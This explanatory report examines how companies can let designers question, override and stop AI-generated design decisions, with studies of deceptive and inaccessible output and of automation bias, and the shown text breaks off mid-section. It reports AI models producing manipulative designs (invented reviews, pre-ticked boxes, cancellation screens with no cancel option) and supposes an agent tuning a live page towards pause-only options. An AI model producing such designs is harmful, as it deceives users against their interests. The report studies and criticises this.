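# How companies can let designers challenge and override AI-generated design decisions

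## What is an AI-generated design decision, and what does it mean to override one?

Designers decide what a product looks like and how it behaves. Product and interface designers lay out the screens of apps and websites, choose or approve the words on the buttons, and decide what happens after each click. Graphic designers do similar work with type and images, and architects with buildings. In a software company, an interface designer usually works with a product manager, who chooses which problems the team works on and in what order, and with engineers, who write the code. Until recently, the designer was often the only one of the three who could produce a convincing screen quickly, so a designer worked on most screens.

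AI tools have ended that. With Google's Stitch, anyone can describe a product in plain language and get detailed screens. Banks (2026) suggested in *Introducing “vibe design” with Stitch* that users start with the business objective, whereas a designer would once have started with a wireframe (a bare sketch of the layout). Stitch can then produce several variants, join screens into a clickable prototype, generate the logical next screen after a click, and export the result to programmers' tools.

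Figma makes the most widely used design software: 83% of the 1,478 designers and builders who answered UX Tools' *State of Prototyping* (2026) use it every week. Its Figma Make product turns a prompt into a working prototype. Figma (2026) told investors in February that non-designers, among them developers, product managers and marketers, created nearly 60% of all Figma Make files in 2025. That figure counts files and not shipped products, and Figma has every reason to advertise how far its tools have spread. Still, the survey points the same way. Of the non-designers who answered, 51% said that AI-generated code took up half or more of their building time, against 35% of designers without management duties. (UX Tools recruited through its newsletter, social media and sponsors, so the sample probably leans towards enthusiasts.)

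Generated screens also get closer to reaching customers than they used to. In autumn 2024, 37 designers, design researchers, product managers and engineers at one large North American company used a screen generator for a week. *The GenUI Study* (Chen, Knearem and Li, 2025) summed up the tool's usefulness to them as "good first draft, tough last mile". Tools have since come to do more of the work that follows the first draft. In May 2026, according to VentureBeat's *Are designers the new SWEs* (2026), Figma Make became able to open a company's existing code, change it from the design canvas and send the change back to the engineers. In October Figma began releasing Code Layers, with which a team can push a prototype from the canvas to the live product. Figma (2026) reported with its third-quarter results that, by the end of that month, 65% of customers paying more than $10,000 a year were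 using its AI agent weekly.

An AI-generated design decision is a choice about how a product looks or behaves that an AI system made or proposed, such as a layout, a default setting, a wording, or an image. These count as decisions because a ten-word prompt leaves hundreds of details open, and the generator fills in all of them. Anyone who accepts the screen also accepts those details, including any that nobody noticed.

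### A cancellation page with no way to cancel

Suppose a company sells a monthly membership, and a product manager whose target is to lose fewer members asks an AI tool for a cancellation page. The tool produces a tidy page in the company's colours that lists the member's benefits above a single button, "Pause membership". It has no button for cancelling. This example is hypothetical, but *Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025), an audit of online-shop components written by AI models, found cancellation screens that offered only a pause option.

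Nothing on the page is false, but it has no cancel button. A member who came to cancel cannot do it here, and starts paying again when the pause runs out. A pause is useful to someone going abroad for three months, and offering one beside a cancel button would be unobjectionable.

An interface that steers people into choices against their interests is a deceptive design. The designer Harry Brignull coined the older name, "dark patterns", in 2010 and later gave up the word "dark" because of its negative associations, as Baroni, Puska and Pereira (2026), in *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon*, recount. Chen, Shen and colleagues worked with a classification that has five broad strategies:

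- Interface interference uses the presentation to push users towards certain choices.
- Forced action makes users complete extra steps before they can use a feature.
- Social engineering plays on social pressure or common biases.
- Sneaking hides or delays important information.
- Obstruction makes an action needlessly difficult, to discourage it.

They filed the pause-only screen under forced action. Obstruction would seem to fit about as well.

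Baroni and colleagues consider a design deceptive only if it was meant to deceive. They call a design that is bad because its maker lacked knowledge or experience an "anti-pattern". That distinction is hard to apply to AI output. The product manager asked for a cancellation page and may never have thought about leaving out the exit. Chen, Shen and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to label screens by eye, since the same colour or layout can be harmless or manipulative. They had each model write out why its component looked as it did, what made it appear, and everything a user could do with it. Those answers helped the labelling, but they are also generated text and don't prove a motive. A company deciding whether to release the page can more easily judge its effect than the intention behind it, by checking whether a member who wants to leave can do so from that page.

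To answer that with any authority, an objector needs an ethical guideline, meaning a written standard for checking designs. It can be a company principle, a professional code or a legal rule, such as the ban in the European Union's Digital Services Act on deceiving or unduly nudging users. Some guidelines are much easier to check a design against than others. "We put members first" is of little use to an objector, because the product manager can reply that a pause is good for members. The pause-only page would plainly break a more specific principle, such as "members can leave in as few steps as they took to join".

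Several people could object to the page. The designer might see it in a review, an engineer might question it while merging the code, and a researcher might watch a test participant search for the exit. A lawyer could also object, as could a support agent who answers the angry emails, or the product manager after a second look.

### Options, drafts and live changes

How much these people can challenge or override depends on how the page reaches them. Engineers have long graded automation by how much it leaves to the human. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, defines five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer. For design work,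 three situations matter most.

In the first, the AI offers options and nothing happens until a person picks one. This is close to Feng and colleagues' collaborator level, where the user can freely change the agent's work and take over at any point. Rejecting an option takes one click, but all the options may share a flaw. A designer who asks for three cancellation pages could get three attractive layouts of the same pause button, and would feel they were exercising judgement by choosing the best one.

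In the second, the AI's draft is already in the build and ships on schedule unless someone objects. The nearest level on the scale is approver, at which the agent involves the user only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or meets a condition that calls for approval. A missing cancel button meets none of these criteria unless someone has written a condition for it beforehand. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists how to keep users from drifting into meaningless approvals as an open problem at this level.

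Figma Make's route into production is stricter than that. VentureBeat reported that its edits arrive as a pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues review before accepting it, and that they go through the same automated tests, security checks and code reviews as any engineer's work. Someone can object at that stage, but reviewers mainly look for faulty code, and the code for the pause-only page may be fine.

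In the third situation, the AI changes the live product without review. For example, an agent might have permission to rewrite the cancellation page, test versions on real members and keep whichever loses the fewest. It would tend towards the pause-only page, because it would count members who could not find how to cancel as retained. At the observer level, people can only read activity logs and press an emergency off switch, so they can object only after members have seen the page.

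It is unclear how many companies let AI work this way, but few people in the trade say they want it. In the UX Tools survey, 1.4% said they trusted AI output fully with no oversight, and another 8.1% shipped it with minor tweaks. About a quarter wanted a review before shipping, and the largest group, 34.2%, treated the output as a first draft to edit heavily. These answers describe attitudes and do not establish what people do with AI output just before a release.

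### Questioning, overriding, escalating, stopping

People often use "override" loosely to mean any kind of pushback. This section separates four acts, because a company can welcome one of them and make the next impossible.

- *Questioning* is asking why a design is the way it is, or saying that it seems to break a guideline. "Where is the cancel button?" is enough. It changes nothing by itself.
- *Overriding* is rejecting or changing what the AI produced, so that the human decision takes effect. The designer adds a "Cancel membership" button and members see it.
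- *Escalating* is passing a disagreement to someone with more authority under a known procedure. The product manager wants to keep the page as it is, so the designer takes the dispute to, say, the head of product.
- *Stopping a release* is holding the design back until someone has answered the objection. The right to do this is stop authority.

By definition, an override has to take effect, so a designer who corrects the page in a Figma file has not overridden the decision if the engineers ship the generated version. Escalating may also have no effect if nobody holds stop authority, since the page can go live while the head of product is still reading the message. Stop authority does not include the right to choose the replacement, so someone may be able to hold the page for a week but have no say over what appears on it afterwards.

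All of this requires that people can find out what happened. Transparency inside a company means that colleagues can learn which parts of a design came from an AI system, what someone asked it for, and who accepted the result. Transparency towards users means that members can see what choices they have and what each one leads to, and can learn about the AI's part in the design when it is relevant to their choice. A company could fully document the pause-only page for its staff and still hide the way to leave from its members.

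Accountability means that an identifiable person must explain a decision and answer for its consequences. Generated designs make accountability easy to lose. The product manager can blame the tool for leaving out the button, the engineer can point to a passed code review, and the designer can say that nobody consulted them.

### Who decides, and whether faster tools change it

Designers mostly advise. Budd (2026), drawing on long experience in the trade, writes in *The Bull And Bear Case For Digital Design* that product managers usually frame the problem, engineers determine what is feasible or affordable, and designers are supposed to improve the result without disturbing the plan too much. Designers bring research clips, support tickets and prototypes to the meeting, everyone agrees that the point matters, and the team carries on with its existing roadmap. Chen, Shen and colleagues, summarising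 earlier research, note that the same holds for ethics: designers who recognise a deceptive design can find it hard to act without influence on the business and support from the organisation. With the pause-only page, the designer can ask about the missing button, but the decision is made by the person whose target the page serves.

In *AI Didn't Kill Design*, Deocadiz (2026) expects AI tools to make things worse for designers who object to decisions, but argues that there was no golden age before them. Companies that pay for products have always held the power over them, Deocadiz argues, and the design process has mainly advanced company goals despite its talk of human needs. Deocadiz draws on seven years as a product designer before the current tools. On one product, it took Deocadiz months of self-initiated research and lobbying to have women counted as an integral part of the target audience.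 On another, Deocadiz failed to talk management out of mechanics modelled on loot boxes (randomised rewards in video games) and ended up designing the system.

On this view, AI amplifies incentives that were already there. Engineers now have a prototype running before anyone has agreed what users need. The conversation then starts from the prototype, whose assumptions may already be built deep into the architecture and hard to change. There is less time to raise concerns, and because shipping now takes less effort, the standard reply is that the team can always change the feature later.

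Budd sees an opportunity in the same facts. Designers had to rely on persuasion because they could not build things themselves. Now a designer can make the better version, test it and in some cases release it, without waiting three months for a place on the roadmap. "Designers may need less permission," Budd writes. But Budd also warns that fewer designers may remain. Product managers and engineers, who already own the roadmap, the metrics and the technical architecture, get the same tools and may stop involving designers early. Many companies also cannot tell great design from plausible design, and plausible design ships because nobody in the meeting feels strongly enough to object.

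Both essays are opinion pieces by practitioners and contain no measurements. They disagree less than they seem to, because they discuss different kinds of designs. Budd's examples are mostly things nobody defends, such as a broken onboarding flow or a confusing upgrade path, which stayed broken for lack of engineering time. Faster tools help with those. Management wanted Deocadiz's loot boxes, and the pause-only page is the same kind of case. A designer could build a version with a working cancel button in an afternoon, but the product manager would still have a retention target and the final say. Needing less permission also helps product managers as much as designers, since a product manager who no longer has to ask can release the pause-only page before a designer has seen it.

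A designer in that situation lacks the right to say no. Budd argues for something similar in *Notes from the future of design* (2026), reasoning that if engineers may reject AI-written code that fails their coding standards, designers should have the same authority over design quality. Budd's argument concerns taste and coherence, and Budd concedes that it can feel personal when a designer tells an executive that a prototype does not work. The case for such a right is probably stronger for ethical guidelines, since a designer who objects to the pause-only page can point to a rule the company has already adopted.

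## How often do AI tools propose designs that break ethical guidelines?

In published tests, AI tools often propose designs that break ethical guidelines, though the rate depends on which screens the researchers ask for and how strictly they judge them. Researchers have measured deceptive design, mostly in online shops, and inaccessible design, meaning pages that people with disabilities find hard or impossible to use. People have to label screens for deceptive design by hand, which is slow, and the main studies cover models from 2024 and 2025. Software can check part of accessibility automatically, so those tests include models from 2026.

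### Twenty shoe shops

In *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (2024), Krauß, McGill and colleagues had 20 people build web pages for an invented shoe company with the free version of ChatGPT. Half made a product page, and half made a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Each person first asked for a working page, then asked twice for changes that would sell more of the company's own shoe or win more subscribers. The researchers wanted the design choices to come from ChatGPT, so they excluded anyone who asked for a specific change, such as a bigger button, or used a word like "force".

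Fourteen of the 20 first versions contained no deceptive design. After the two requests for better results, all 20 pages had at least one, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. ChatGPT added invented customer reviews, low-stock messages and countdown timers, and on some pages it ticked the newsletter box in advance. Only one conversation contained anything like a warning, a remark that pre-ticked boxes need careful handling "to avoid negative reactions".

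Some of what the researchers counted is ordinary sales practice. The most common item was a discount, which isn't deceptive if the shop honours it, and they also counted placing the company's own shoe first on the page. They concede that the categories they added for such cases are debatable. The fake reviews are much harder to defend, because they break European law and OpenAI's usage policies.

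The researchers then gave the prompts from five of the conversations to two other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's final pages had between two and six deceptive designs each. Gemini 1.5 Flash's had at most two, partly because it sometimes suggested changes without making them.

With 20 people and one invented shop, the study could not give a reliable rate. It also could not separate the effect of the sales goal from the effect of repeated requests, because both applied to the final pages.

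### The audit of 1,080 shop components

*Deception at Scale*, the audit by Chen and colleagues that found the pause-only cancellation screens, varied the goal given to the models. The researchers picked 15 common parts of an online shop, from the search panel to the cancellation screen, and asked four leading models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3) to generate each one. One version of the prompt stated no priority. A second added nine business rules, such as maximising sales and minimising abandoned carts, and a third added seven usability rules, such as giving users clear feedback. Six attempts at every combination produced 1,080 components, and four people with a background in interaction design labelled all of them.

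They used the classification that the design researcher Colin Gray and three co-authors built by merging 11 earlier schemes from academics and regulators. It divides five broad strategies into 25 narrower approaches, and those into 35 specific tactics. For instance, the countdown timer is a tactic within urgency, which is an approach within social engineering. A labeller therefore has to name a tactic, not just report a vague sense that the screen is pushy.

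Of the 1,080 components, 603 (55.8%) contained at least one deceptive design, and 330 (30.6%) contained two or more. The rate varied enormously between parts of the shop:

- All 72 banners advertising current deals contained a deceptive design.
- Membership sign-up forms had one in 95.8% of cases.
- Cancellation screens and account-creation forms each had one in 81.9% of cases.
- Order-tracking pages had one in 6.9% of cases, and search panels in 5.6%.

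The 55.8% figure is an average over a list the researchers chose, so a company that mostly generates search panels would see far fewer problems. The rates are high on screens where a shop gains by steering the customer, and product managers are most likely to have targets for those same screens.

The choice of model mattered less, though switching suppliers would have helped a little. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest rate, at 46.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 60.7%, with the other two in between.

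With no stated priority, 52.5% of components were deceptive. The business rules raised that by 15.8 percentage points, to 68.3%, and the number of separate deceptive designs rose from 294 to 504. None of the nine business rules calls for deception, and most are ordinary retail sales goals. The usability rules lowered the rate by only 5.8 points, to 46.7%, which could be due to chance. Some usability advice may even encourage deceptive designs, since a flashing sales banner also has "high visibility".

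### What the screen did not show

The team started asking the models to explain their components in writing after labelling the first 30, because whether a component is harmful can depend on its context. A membership form, for example, is harmless if the customer has just clicked "Join", but a trap if it covers the shopping cart and can't be closed.

The team counted 109 forced sign-ups and sign-ins, most of which they found by asking the models what makes a component appear. One model answered that its membership form would appear "after adding items to cart for non-members", and neither the answer nor the form offered a way to close it. The answers also helped the team identify a tactic missing from the classification, which they named "no way back". They found it in 31 components, including shopping carts that sat on top of the page and let the customer go on to the checkout but not remove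 an item.

A designer can ask a tool the same questions in a minute, and a company could keep the answers on file. An answer like "This box blocks the cart until the customer joins" is also much more useful in a meeting than an impression of the layout. But the components were static, so the answers describe behaviour that nobody had built, and the labellers were partly judging the model's written predictions of what would happen on a finished site.

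### How much of the 55.8% holds up

After two of six rounds, the labellers found that their agreement was low and rewrote the definitions that were causing trouble. Agreement over the six rounds averaged 0.82, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and the team counted a tactic only if at least two people had marked it. This level of agreement is respectable, but it shows that these labellers learned to apply one set of definitions consistently, and another team might have written different ones.

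Colour is the part most open to dispute. In 226 cases the tactic was a colour that played on emotion, such as red on the main button, which one model's output described as a way to "create urgency or excitement". Many designers would call a bright checkout button normal practice. Chen and colleagues do not give a rate without colour, but even if all 226 cases were on components with no other fault, removing them would leave 377 deceptive components, or 35%. The rate without colour is therefore between 35% and 55.8%.

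The emotive colours deserve less concern than the missing information, which people are probably much worse at protecting themselves against. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) inserted nine kinds of deceptive design into 55 real consumer websites and had 29 people carry out tasks on them. People avoided misleading visual emphasis and guilt-inducing wording more than 85% of the time, but avoided hidden information, preselected options and trick wording less than half the time. In the shop audit, missing information came up 114 times, half as often as emotive colours, mostly in forms that collected names and email addresses without explaining how the shop would use them.

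Other features of the audit affect the number in both directions. The prompt asked for components that "closely resemble a real-world e-commerce website", with no placeholder text, so the models may have been imitating real shops' habits as instructed, which would raise the number. The researchers also left out JavaScript, the code that makes a page react to its user. This would lower the number, because the components could not have ticking countdowns or pop-ups that appear as a customer leaves, and the shoe-shop pages had both. Invented testimonials appeared 11 times in the shoe shops but never in the components, probably because a single component has little room for them.

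The study is also limited to four models that were near the top of the public rankings when it began in 2025, and it doesn't seem to have been repeated on 2026 models. More capable models might avoid these designs, but they might also be better at hitting the sales targets in the prompt.

### Are human designers any better?

The audit's 55.8% is not directly comparable with the figure in *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019), which crawled 11,000 shopping sites and estimated that at least 11.1% of them used deceptive designs. The 11.1% is a minimum share of whole sites, while the 55.8% is a share of separate components, many of them from the riskiest parts of a shop. The audit's labellers could also read an explanation of every screen. Nobody has had the same labellers judge human and AI-generated versions of the same screens by the same rules, so the evidence cannot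 show whether human or AI-generated designs are deceptive more often.

Chen and colleagues compared only the mix of deceptive tactics, which differed a lot between human-made sites and AI-generated components. Social engineering, such as low-stock messages and notices about other customers' purchases, made up 91.0% of the deceptive designs on the human-made sites and 14.0% of those among the generated components. Interface interference made up 5.6% of the human-made cases and 63.2% of the generated ones, and forced action made up 0.3% and 15.3%, respectively.

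Part of the gap may come from how shops acquire their tactics. Mathur and colleagues found outside suppliers selling ready-made pressure messages, including a plugin advertised as able to create fake orders for display. A model writing one component has no such plugin and works with layout, colour and wording. The different methods must also account for some of the gap, since the crawlers had no access to design rationales.

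A company's review checklist based on familiar dark patterns would therefore cover the wrong problems. It would catch a fake stock counter but could easily miss a box with no close button or a form with no privacy notice. Whether designers notice such omissions is a separate question from how often the tools produce them.

### Better prompts help somewhat

If business rules in the prompt make designs worse, other rules might make them better. Chen and colleagues tested this by writing three new instructions and generating 216 more components, using six of the component types and the models with the lowest and highest rates of deceptive designs. One instruction told the model to avoid deceptive or manipulative patterns. Another used six rules to describe what a deceptive design does, such as hiding important information. The longest gave twelve rules based on human values, such as protecting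 users' economic interests, ensuring informed consent, and helping users feel calm and in control.

The table shows how many of each model's 36 components still contained a deceptive design. The first two rows cover the matching components from the original audit.

| Added to the prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 | 17 | 39 (54.2%) |
| Usability rules | 19 | 22 | 41 (56.9%) |
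| "Avoid deceptive patterns" | 17 | 18 | 35 (48.6%) |
| Six rules defining deception | 16 | 17 | 33 (45.8%) |
| Twelve human-values rules | 11 | 17 | 28 (38.9%) |

The human-values rules produced the largest fall, 15.3 points, but all of it came from Gemini. DeepSeek's count did not change. The sample is also small. If all five prompts worked equally well, differences this large would still appear about one time in five (p = 0.21). The result is encouraging but only weak evidence that the values prompt would do best again.

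Under the human-values prompt, cases of interface interference fell from 43 to 26 and forced action from 15 to 6, but social engineering, which includes pressure tactics, stayed at 11. One model replaced a "Buy Now" button with "View Details", and others chose neutral colours. The six component types did not include the cancellation screen, so it is unknown whether any of these prompts would have produced a cancel button.

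The researchers also never combined the human-values rules with the business rules. A real company's prompt would probably contain both a retention target and a paragraph of principles, and the models would have to weigh one against the other.

Asking a model to clean up afterwards has had similar results. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o, told to make web elements less manipulative, removed the suspect code in 45% of cases and sometimes introduced new deceptive elements. Adding principles to the prompt takes little effort, so a company might as well do it. But even the best prompt left problems in more than a third of the components, and a person would have to catch them.

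One of the twelve rules told the models to avoid bias, but the labellers checked only for deceptive designs, so the study cannot show whether that rule had any effect. Stereotyped images and wording need separate tests.

### Accessibility tests on newer models

Software can check a web page in seconds against parts of the detailed standard for accessibility, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, but deceptive design has no equally good checker. Baroni and colleagues cite a 2024 review that lists 64 types of deceptive pattern, and existing detection tools could identify only half of them.

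For the AI Model Accessibility Checker (AIMAC), a public benchmark, 37 models generated 28 kinds of web page from prompts that didn't mention accessibility. In the January 2026 results, the average model produced 385 violations, or about 14 a page. Low-contrast text accounted for 82.8% of them. Low contrast makes text tiring for many people to read and unreadable for some, but the rarer faults can be worse, because a blind person's screen reader cannot announce a form field or link that has no label.

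Newer models were not reliably better. OpenAI's GPT 5.2 Pro had the best score, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview came last, behind the older Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Claude Opus 4.5 produced 810 violations, more than twice the average.

Microsoft's *A11y LLM Eval report* covers later models and sets a pass mark. Of 1,280 samples that eight models produced without accessibility instructions, 12% passed. The best model, GPT-5.4 Mini, passed 25% of the time, and no sample passed on the hardest case, a dark-themed shopping home page. *AI-generated accessibility, an update*, a post from the same project, reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview still fail the checks by default.

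Instructions worked far better for accessibility than against deceptive design. In Microsoft's tests, a basic instruction raised the pass rate by as much as 48.5 points, and a "skill", a package of guidance that a coding agent can load, raised it by as much as 88.1. One likely reason is that a model can aim for a specific contrast ratio, while "respect the user's autonomy" is open to interpretation. Another is that accessibility rules rarely conflict with sales targets. The automated checks may also test for exactly what the guidance covers.

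It is unclear whether AI tools are making the web less accessible overall. *Tolerating Inaccessibility*, by the accessibility organisation WebAIM, reports that the average number of detected errors on the top million home pages rose from 51 in 2025 to 56.1 in 2026. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) notes that WebAIM names AI-assisted coding as a likely contributor. In contrast, AIMAC's *Business* results show 76.2% fewer detected problems on AI-generated business pages than on real ones. But AIMAC and WebAIM used different checking tools, and a page that a model wrote in one go is probably simpler than a company site that has grown for years.

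Automated checks also miss some accessibility faults. A picture with the description "image" passes because a description exists, but that description is useless to someone who can't see the picture. Calò, Gurita and De Russis (2026) looked for faults of this kind in 300 generated interfaces and reported 541 in *Measuring the Semantic Accessibility Gap in LLM-Generated Web UIs*. The most common were vague button labels and links like "Read more".

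That total is doubtful. The paper's breakdown by type adds up to 1,086, about twice as many. The judges were AI models, which caught 80% to 92% of the faults the researchers had planted. The researchers did not report how often the models raised false alarms. Four human experts who checked a sample agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. They disagreed, for example, over whether a "Submit" button is clear enough on a page with a single form.

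## Can designers tell when the AI is wrong, and are their overrides right?

Designers probably miss many of the faults in AI output, and some of their overrides are likely to be mistakes. Both claims are based on experiments with other people, mostly members of the public making decisions that researchers could mark right or wrong. The studies of designers are smaller and measured other things, such as how varied the designers' ideas were or how many planted faults they fixed.

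### How deference builds up

Researchers call the underlying tendency automation bias, which means following an automated recommendation even when other evidence or one's own judgement contradicts it. Even people who think little of AI can do this, because it depends partly on the order of events and on how much work each choice takes. The pause-only cancellation page is an example.

The designer sees the AI's cancellation page before working out what such a page needs, and so starts by judging what is there. First impressions like this are hard to set aside. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw a model's score before making decisions. They anchored on the score, so it did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions.

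The page also looks finished, and nothing on it shows that the cancel button is missing. People tend to check output this fluent only as a formality, according to research reviewed in *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026).

Accepting an AI-generated page takes a click, while objecting means finding out what is missing, explaining why it matters and probably drawing a replacement. This difference in effort seems to matter a great deal. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking the answer was easier than doing the task from scratch.

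Colleagues can add to the extra work. *The Centaur and the Minotaur*, a 2026 discussion paper by Ramalingam, Hunter and Drew for the Design Council in London, describes a lead researcher on a public-service project who had analysed a set of user interviews by hand. The project's sponsor had already received an AI summary of the same interviews and asked why the two accounts differed. The researcher had two decades of experience in the sector, but had to argue against a polished document and felt defensive. The team later changed the order so that the human analysis came first.

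Better tools may not solve this. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by the school's Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that the more rarely an AI fails, the harder and costlier it becomes to motivate people to check it. In the audit of shop components, about one search panel in 18 contained a deceptive design, so a reviewer who has just approved 17 harmless ones has little reason to look closely at the next.

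### What people did when the AI was wrong

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, recruited 108 members of the public online and asked them to pick which of two meals would keep a diabetic person's blood sugar steadier. For each of 20 pairs, people chose alone, then saw the AI's choice, then got one of six kinds of extra help and could change their answer. The researchers marked the answers using American Diabetes Association guidelines. The AI was right 77.5% of the time, and people choosing alone 64.6%.

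In 684 cases the person's first answer differed from the AI's. The table shows what people did next.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person first disagreed with the AI | 481 | 203 |
| Person switched to the AI's answer | 200 (42%) | 94 (46%) |
| Person kept their own answer | 281 (58%) | 109 (54%) |

People switched at about the same rate in both columns, a little under half the time, whether or not they should have. If they could tell good advice from bad, they would have switched much more often in the first column than in the second.

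This experiment didn't study designers, though Ramalingam and colleagues cite it as evidence about them. The "interface design" in its subtitle refers to the AI tool's screen, and the researchers excluded anyone with medical expertise in diabetes. Ramalingam and colleagues also write that over half of participants followed the AI's wrong recommendations, a figure that probably comes from the 54.3% of wrong-advice cases in which the person was wrong both before and after seeing the advice. Those people had already picked the worse meal, so the AI didn't cause their mistake. Better evidence of automation bias comes from the 94 people who abandoned a right answer, 46% of those who were right before seeing the wrong advice.

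The six kinds of help were a written explanation, a labelled picture, confidence levels for the AI and the person, a request that people estimate both levels themselves, reflective questions written by the AI, and a chart of past results. Only 18 people tried each one. Showing confidence levels was the only kind of help that clearly improved accuracy. The paper's text and tables conflict on several of the others.

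### When the AI gives reasons

A field experiment led by Jacqueline Lane at Harvard Business School suggests that written explanations can backfire, even though people can check the reasons they give. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 non-experts screened 48 entries to a 2024 global health competition run by MIT Solve. Ramalingam and colleagues counted over 3,000 screening decisions. Screening early-stage projects is closer to a design review than choosing a meal is, because reviewers have to weigh several qualities at once.

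*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) reports that screeners who received bare AI recommendations made better decisions than people without AI. Screeners who received the same recommendations with written reasons did not, although they complied with them more. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* adds that the reasons could suppress "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects flawed advice.

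This seems to conflict with the audit of shop components, in which asking the models for explanations helped the labellers find forced sign-ups. But the screeners read arguments for accepting a recommendation, while the labellers read descriptions of what a component would do, such as when a box would appear, that weren't meant to persuade them. A company that wants explanations from its design tools should probably ask for descriptions like these.

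### Do designers do better?

Designers have training that the meal-choosers lacked, but there is little evidence that it protects them. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) studied design fixation, which means sticking to an example without realising it. They gave 60 participants 20 minutes to sketch as many ideas as possible for the avatar of a kind, caring chatbot. Everyone saw the same example avatar, which had 14 distinctive features. A third had no other source of inspiration, a third could use Google's image search, and a third could use Midjourney, an AI image generator.

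Two raters who did not know the purpose of the experiment counted how many of the 14 features appeared in each sketch. The Midjourney group copied the example more than the others did. They also produced fewer ideas, with less variety and originality, than the people who had no help. Writing prompts seems to have been part of the problem, because people described features of the example to the generator. The generated images then gave them something new to copy.

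The experiment used the May 2023 version of Midjourney and measured creativity, not ethics. A designer can fixate on an avatar that raises no ethical concerns. The finding still matters for the cancellation page, because a designer who starts with three generated layouts of a pause button will probably sketch another pause button layout.

Ramalingam and colleagues also describe a comparison of designers with different amounts of experience. They report that the experienced designers used AI mainly for refinement and discarded whatever got in the way of their own decisions. One rejected much of the output as "overly ornate". The novices accepted more of the output, especially early on, when a team decides what the problem is. The difference is plausible, but ornament is a matter of taste, and confidence about taste may not carry over to spotting a missing privacy notice. In a 2020 study cited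 in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, dermatologists, despite their expertise, became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) looked directly at values and harms in *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*. They asked 18 designers with two to 24 years of experience to invent an AI product for other designers. Each designer picked one value, such as privacy, autonomy or efficiency, and had 20 minutes to sketch a concept around it with tools like ChatGPT. The researchers listened to them think aloud and then interviewed them.

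The researchers judged that 13 of the 18 designers accepted the AI's ideas too early. Several realised this afterwards. One said that the suggestions had looked technically plausible and in line with the chosen value, which created "a false sense" of having explored the options. Designers who made themselves pause before accepting a suggestion found more problems. One had taken the first coherent answer, but noticed faults after thinking it over and asking some questions.

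The designers were better at sensing harm than at saying what a good result would look like. Sixteen struggled to turn the value they were designing for into anything concrete. One felt that the AI's version of user control gave "the appearance of choice without real agency", but could not explain exactly why it was wrong. Nobody noticed some faults until the researchers examined the sketches. For example, one concept built around autonomy automatically checked designers' work against company standards but gave them no visible way to overrule it.

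The study had no comparison group working without AI, so these designers might have settled too early anyway. It does suggest that many designers can sense when the AI is wrong, but a suspicion without a reason is easy to dismiss, even for the designer who has it.

### Should the designer go first?

Ramalingam and colleagues' main recommendation to companies is that designers form and state their own judgement before they see any AI output, because afterwards anyone who disagrees with the AI has to justify it. They compare a design team to a centaur, which has a human head and an animal's body, when designers frame the problem and set the direction before using AI. They compare it to a minotaur, which has a bull's head and a human body, when the AI frames the problem and generates the options, and people choose among them.

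Their example of good practice is the London firm Zaha Hadid Architects. Its architects write the brief, set the constraints and prompt image generators for concepts. They take only about 10 to 15% of the results forward to 3D modelling. That figure seems to date from 2023, when the firm was using DALL-E 2.

The figure shows that the architects are selective, but not that they can catch mistakes. Discarding an image is easy when 20 others are waiting. The figure doesn't show whether the architects kept the right images, or whether they would reject a flawed design that was already in the build with a deadline approaching. The firm also reports productivity gains of up to 50% in the middle stages of design, but those gains don't measure the architects' judgement.

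Researchers have tested the order of work more directly with "cognitive forcing" steps, which make people think before they can accept an AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared three such steps with two kinds of explanation and with no AI at all. The steps reduced over-reliance, but people often found the most effective ones the most frustrating, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) recounts.

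Later results are less encouraging:

- In *AI Watchdog*'s summary of an experiment on psychiatric risk decisions, three forcing steps failed to reduce the AI's influence on 373 participants. They failed especially with people who do not much enjoy thinking hard.
- *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) had people write their own response before they saw the AI's. This did not protect the quality of the work from the AI's errors. People also leaned on the AI more once they no longer had to write first, perhaps because they were tired of the effort.
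- The meal experiment itself made everyone choose alone first, and people still gave up 46% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them. Without a group that saw the AI's choice first, it can't show whether the order helped at all.

The writing experiment is the closest of these to design, since people were making something, and its results are a reason not to require designers to draw every screen before they may generate one. A lighter requirement might be practical even in a busy week. Before opening the tool, the designer could write two or three lines on what a member must be able to do on the page. "Leave, in as few steps as joining" takes a minute to write, and the designer can check any generated page against it. None of these experiments tested such a list. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes document-evaluation software that enforces a similar order, showing reviewers the AI's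 assessment beside their own only after they have finished theirs.

### Is the team better than its stronger member?

Ramalingam and colleagues also claim that teams led by humans outperform both the best algorithm and the best human experts. Research on human-AI teams has found that, on average, they do not.

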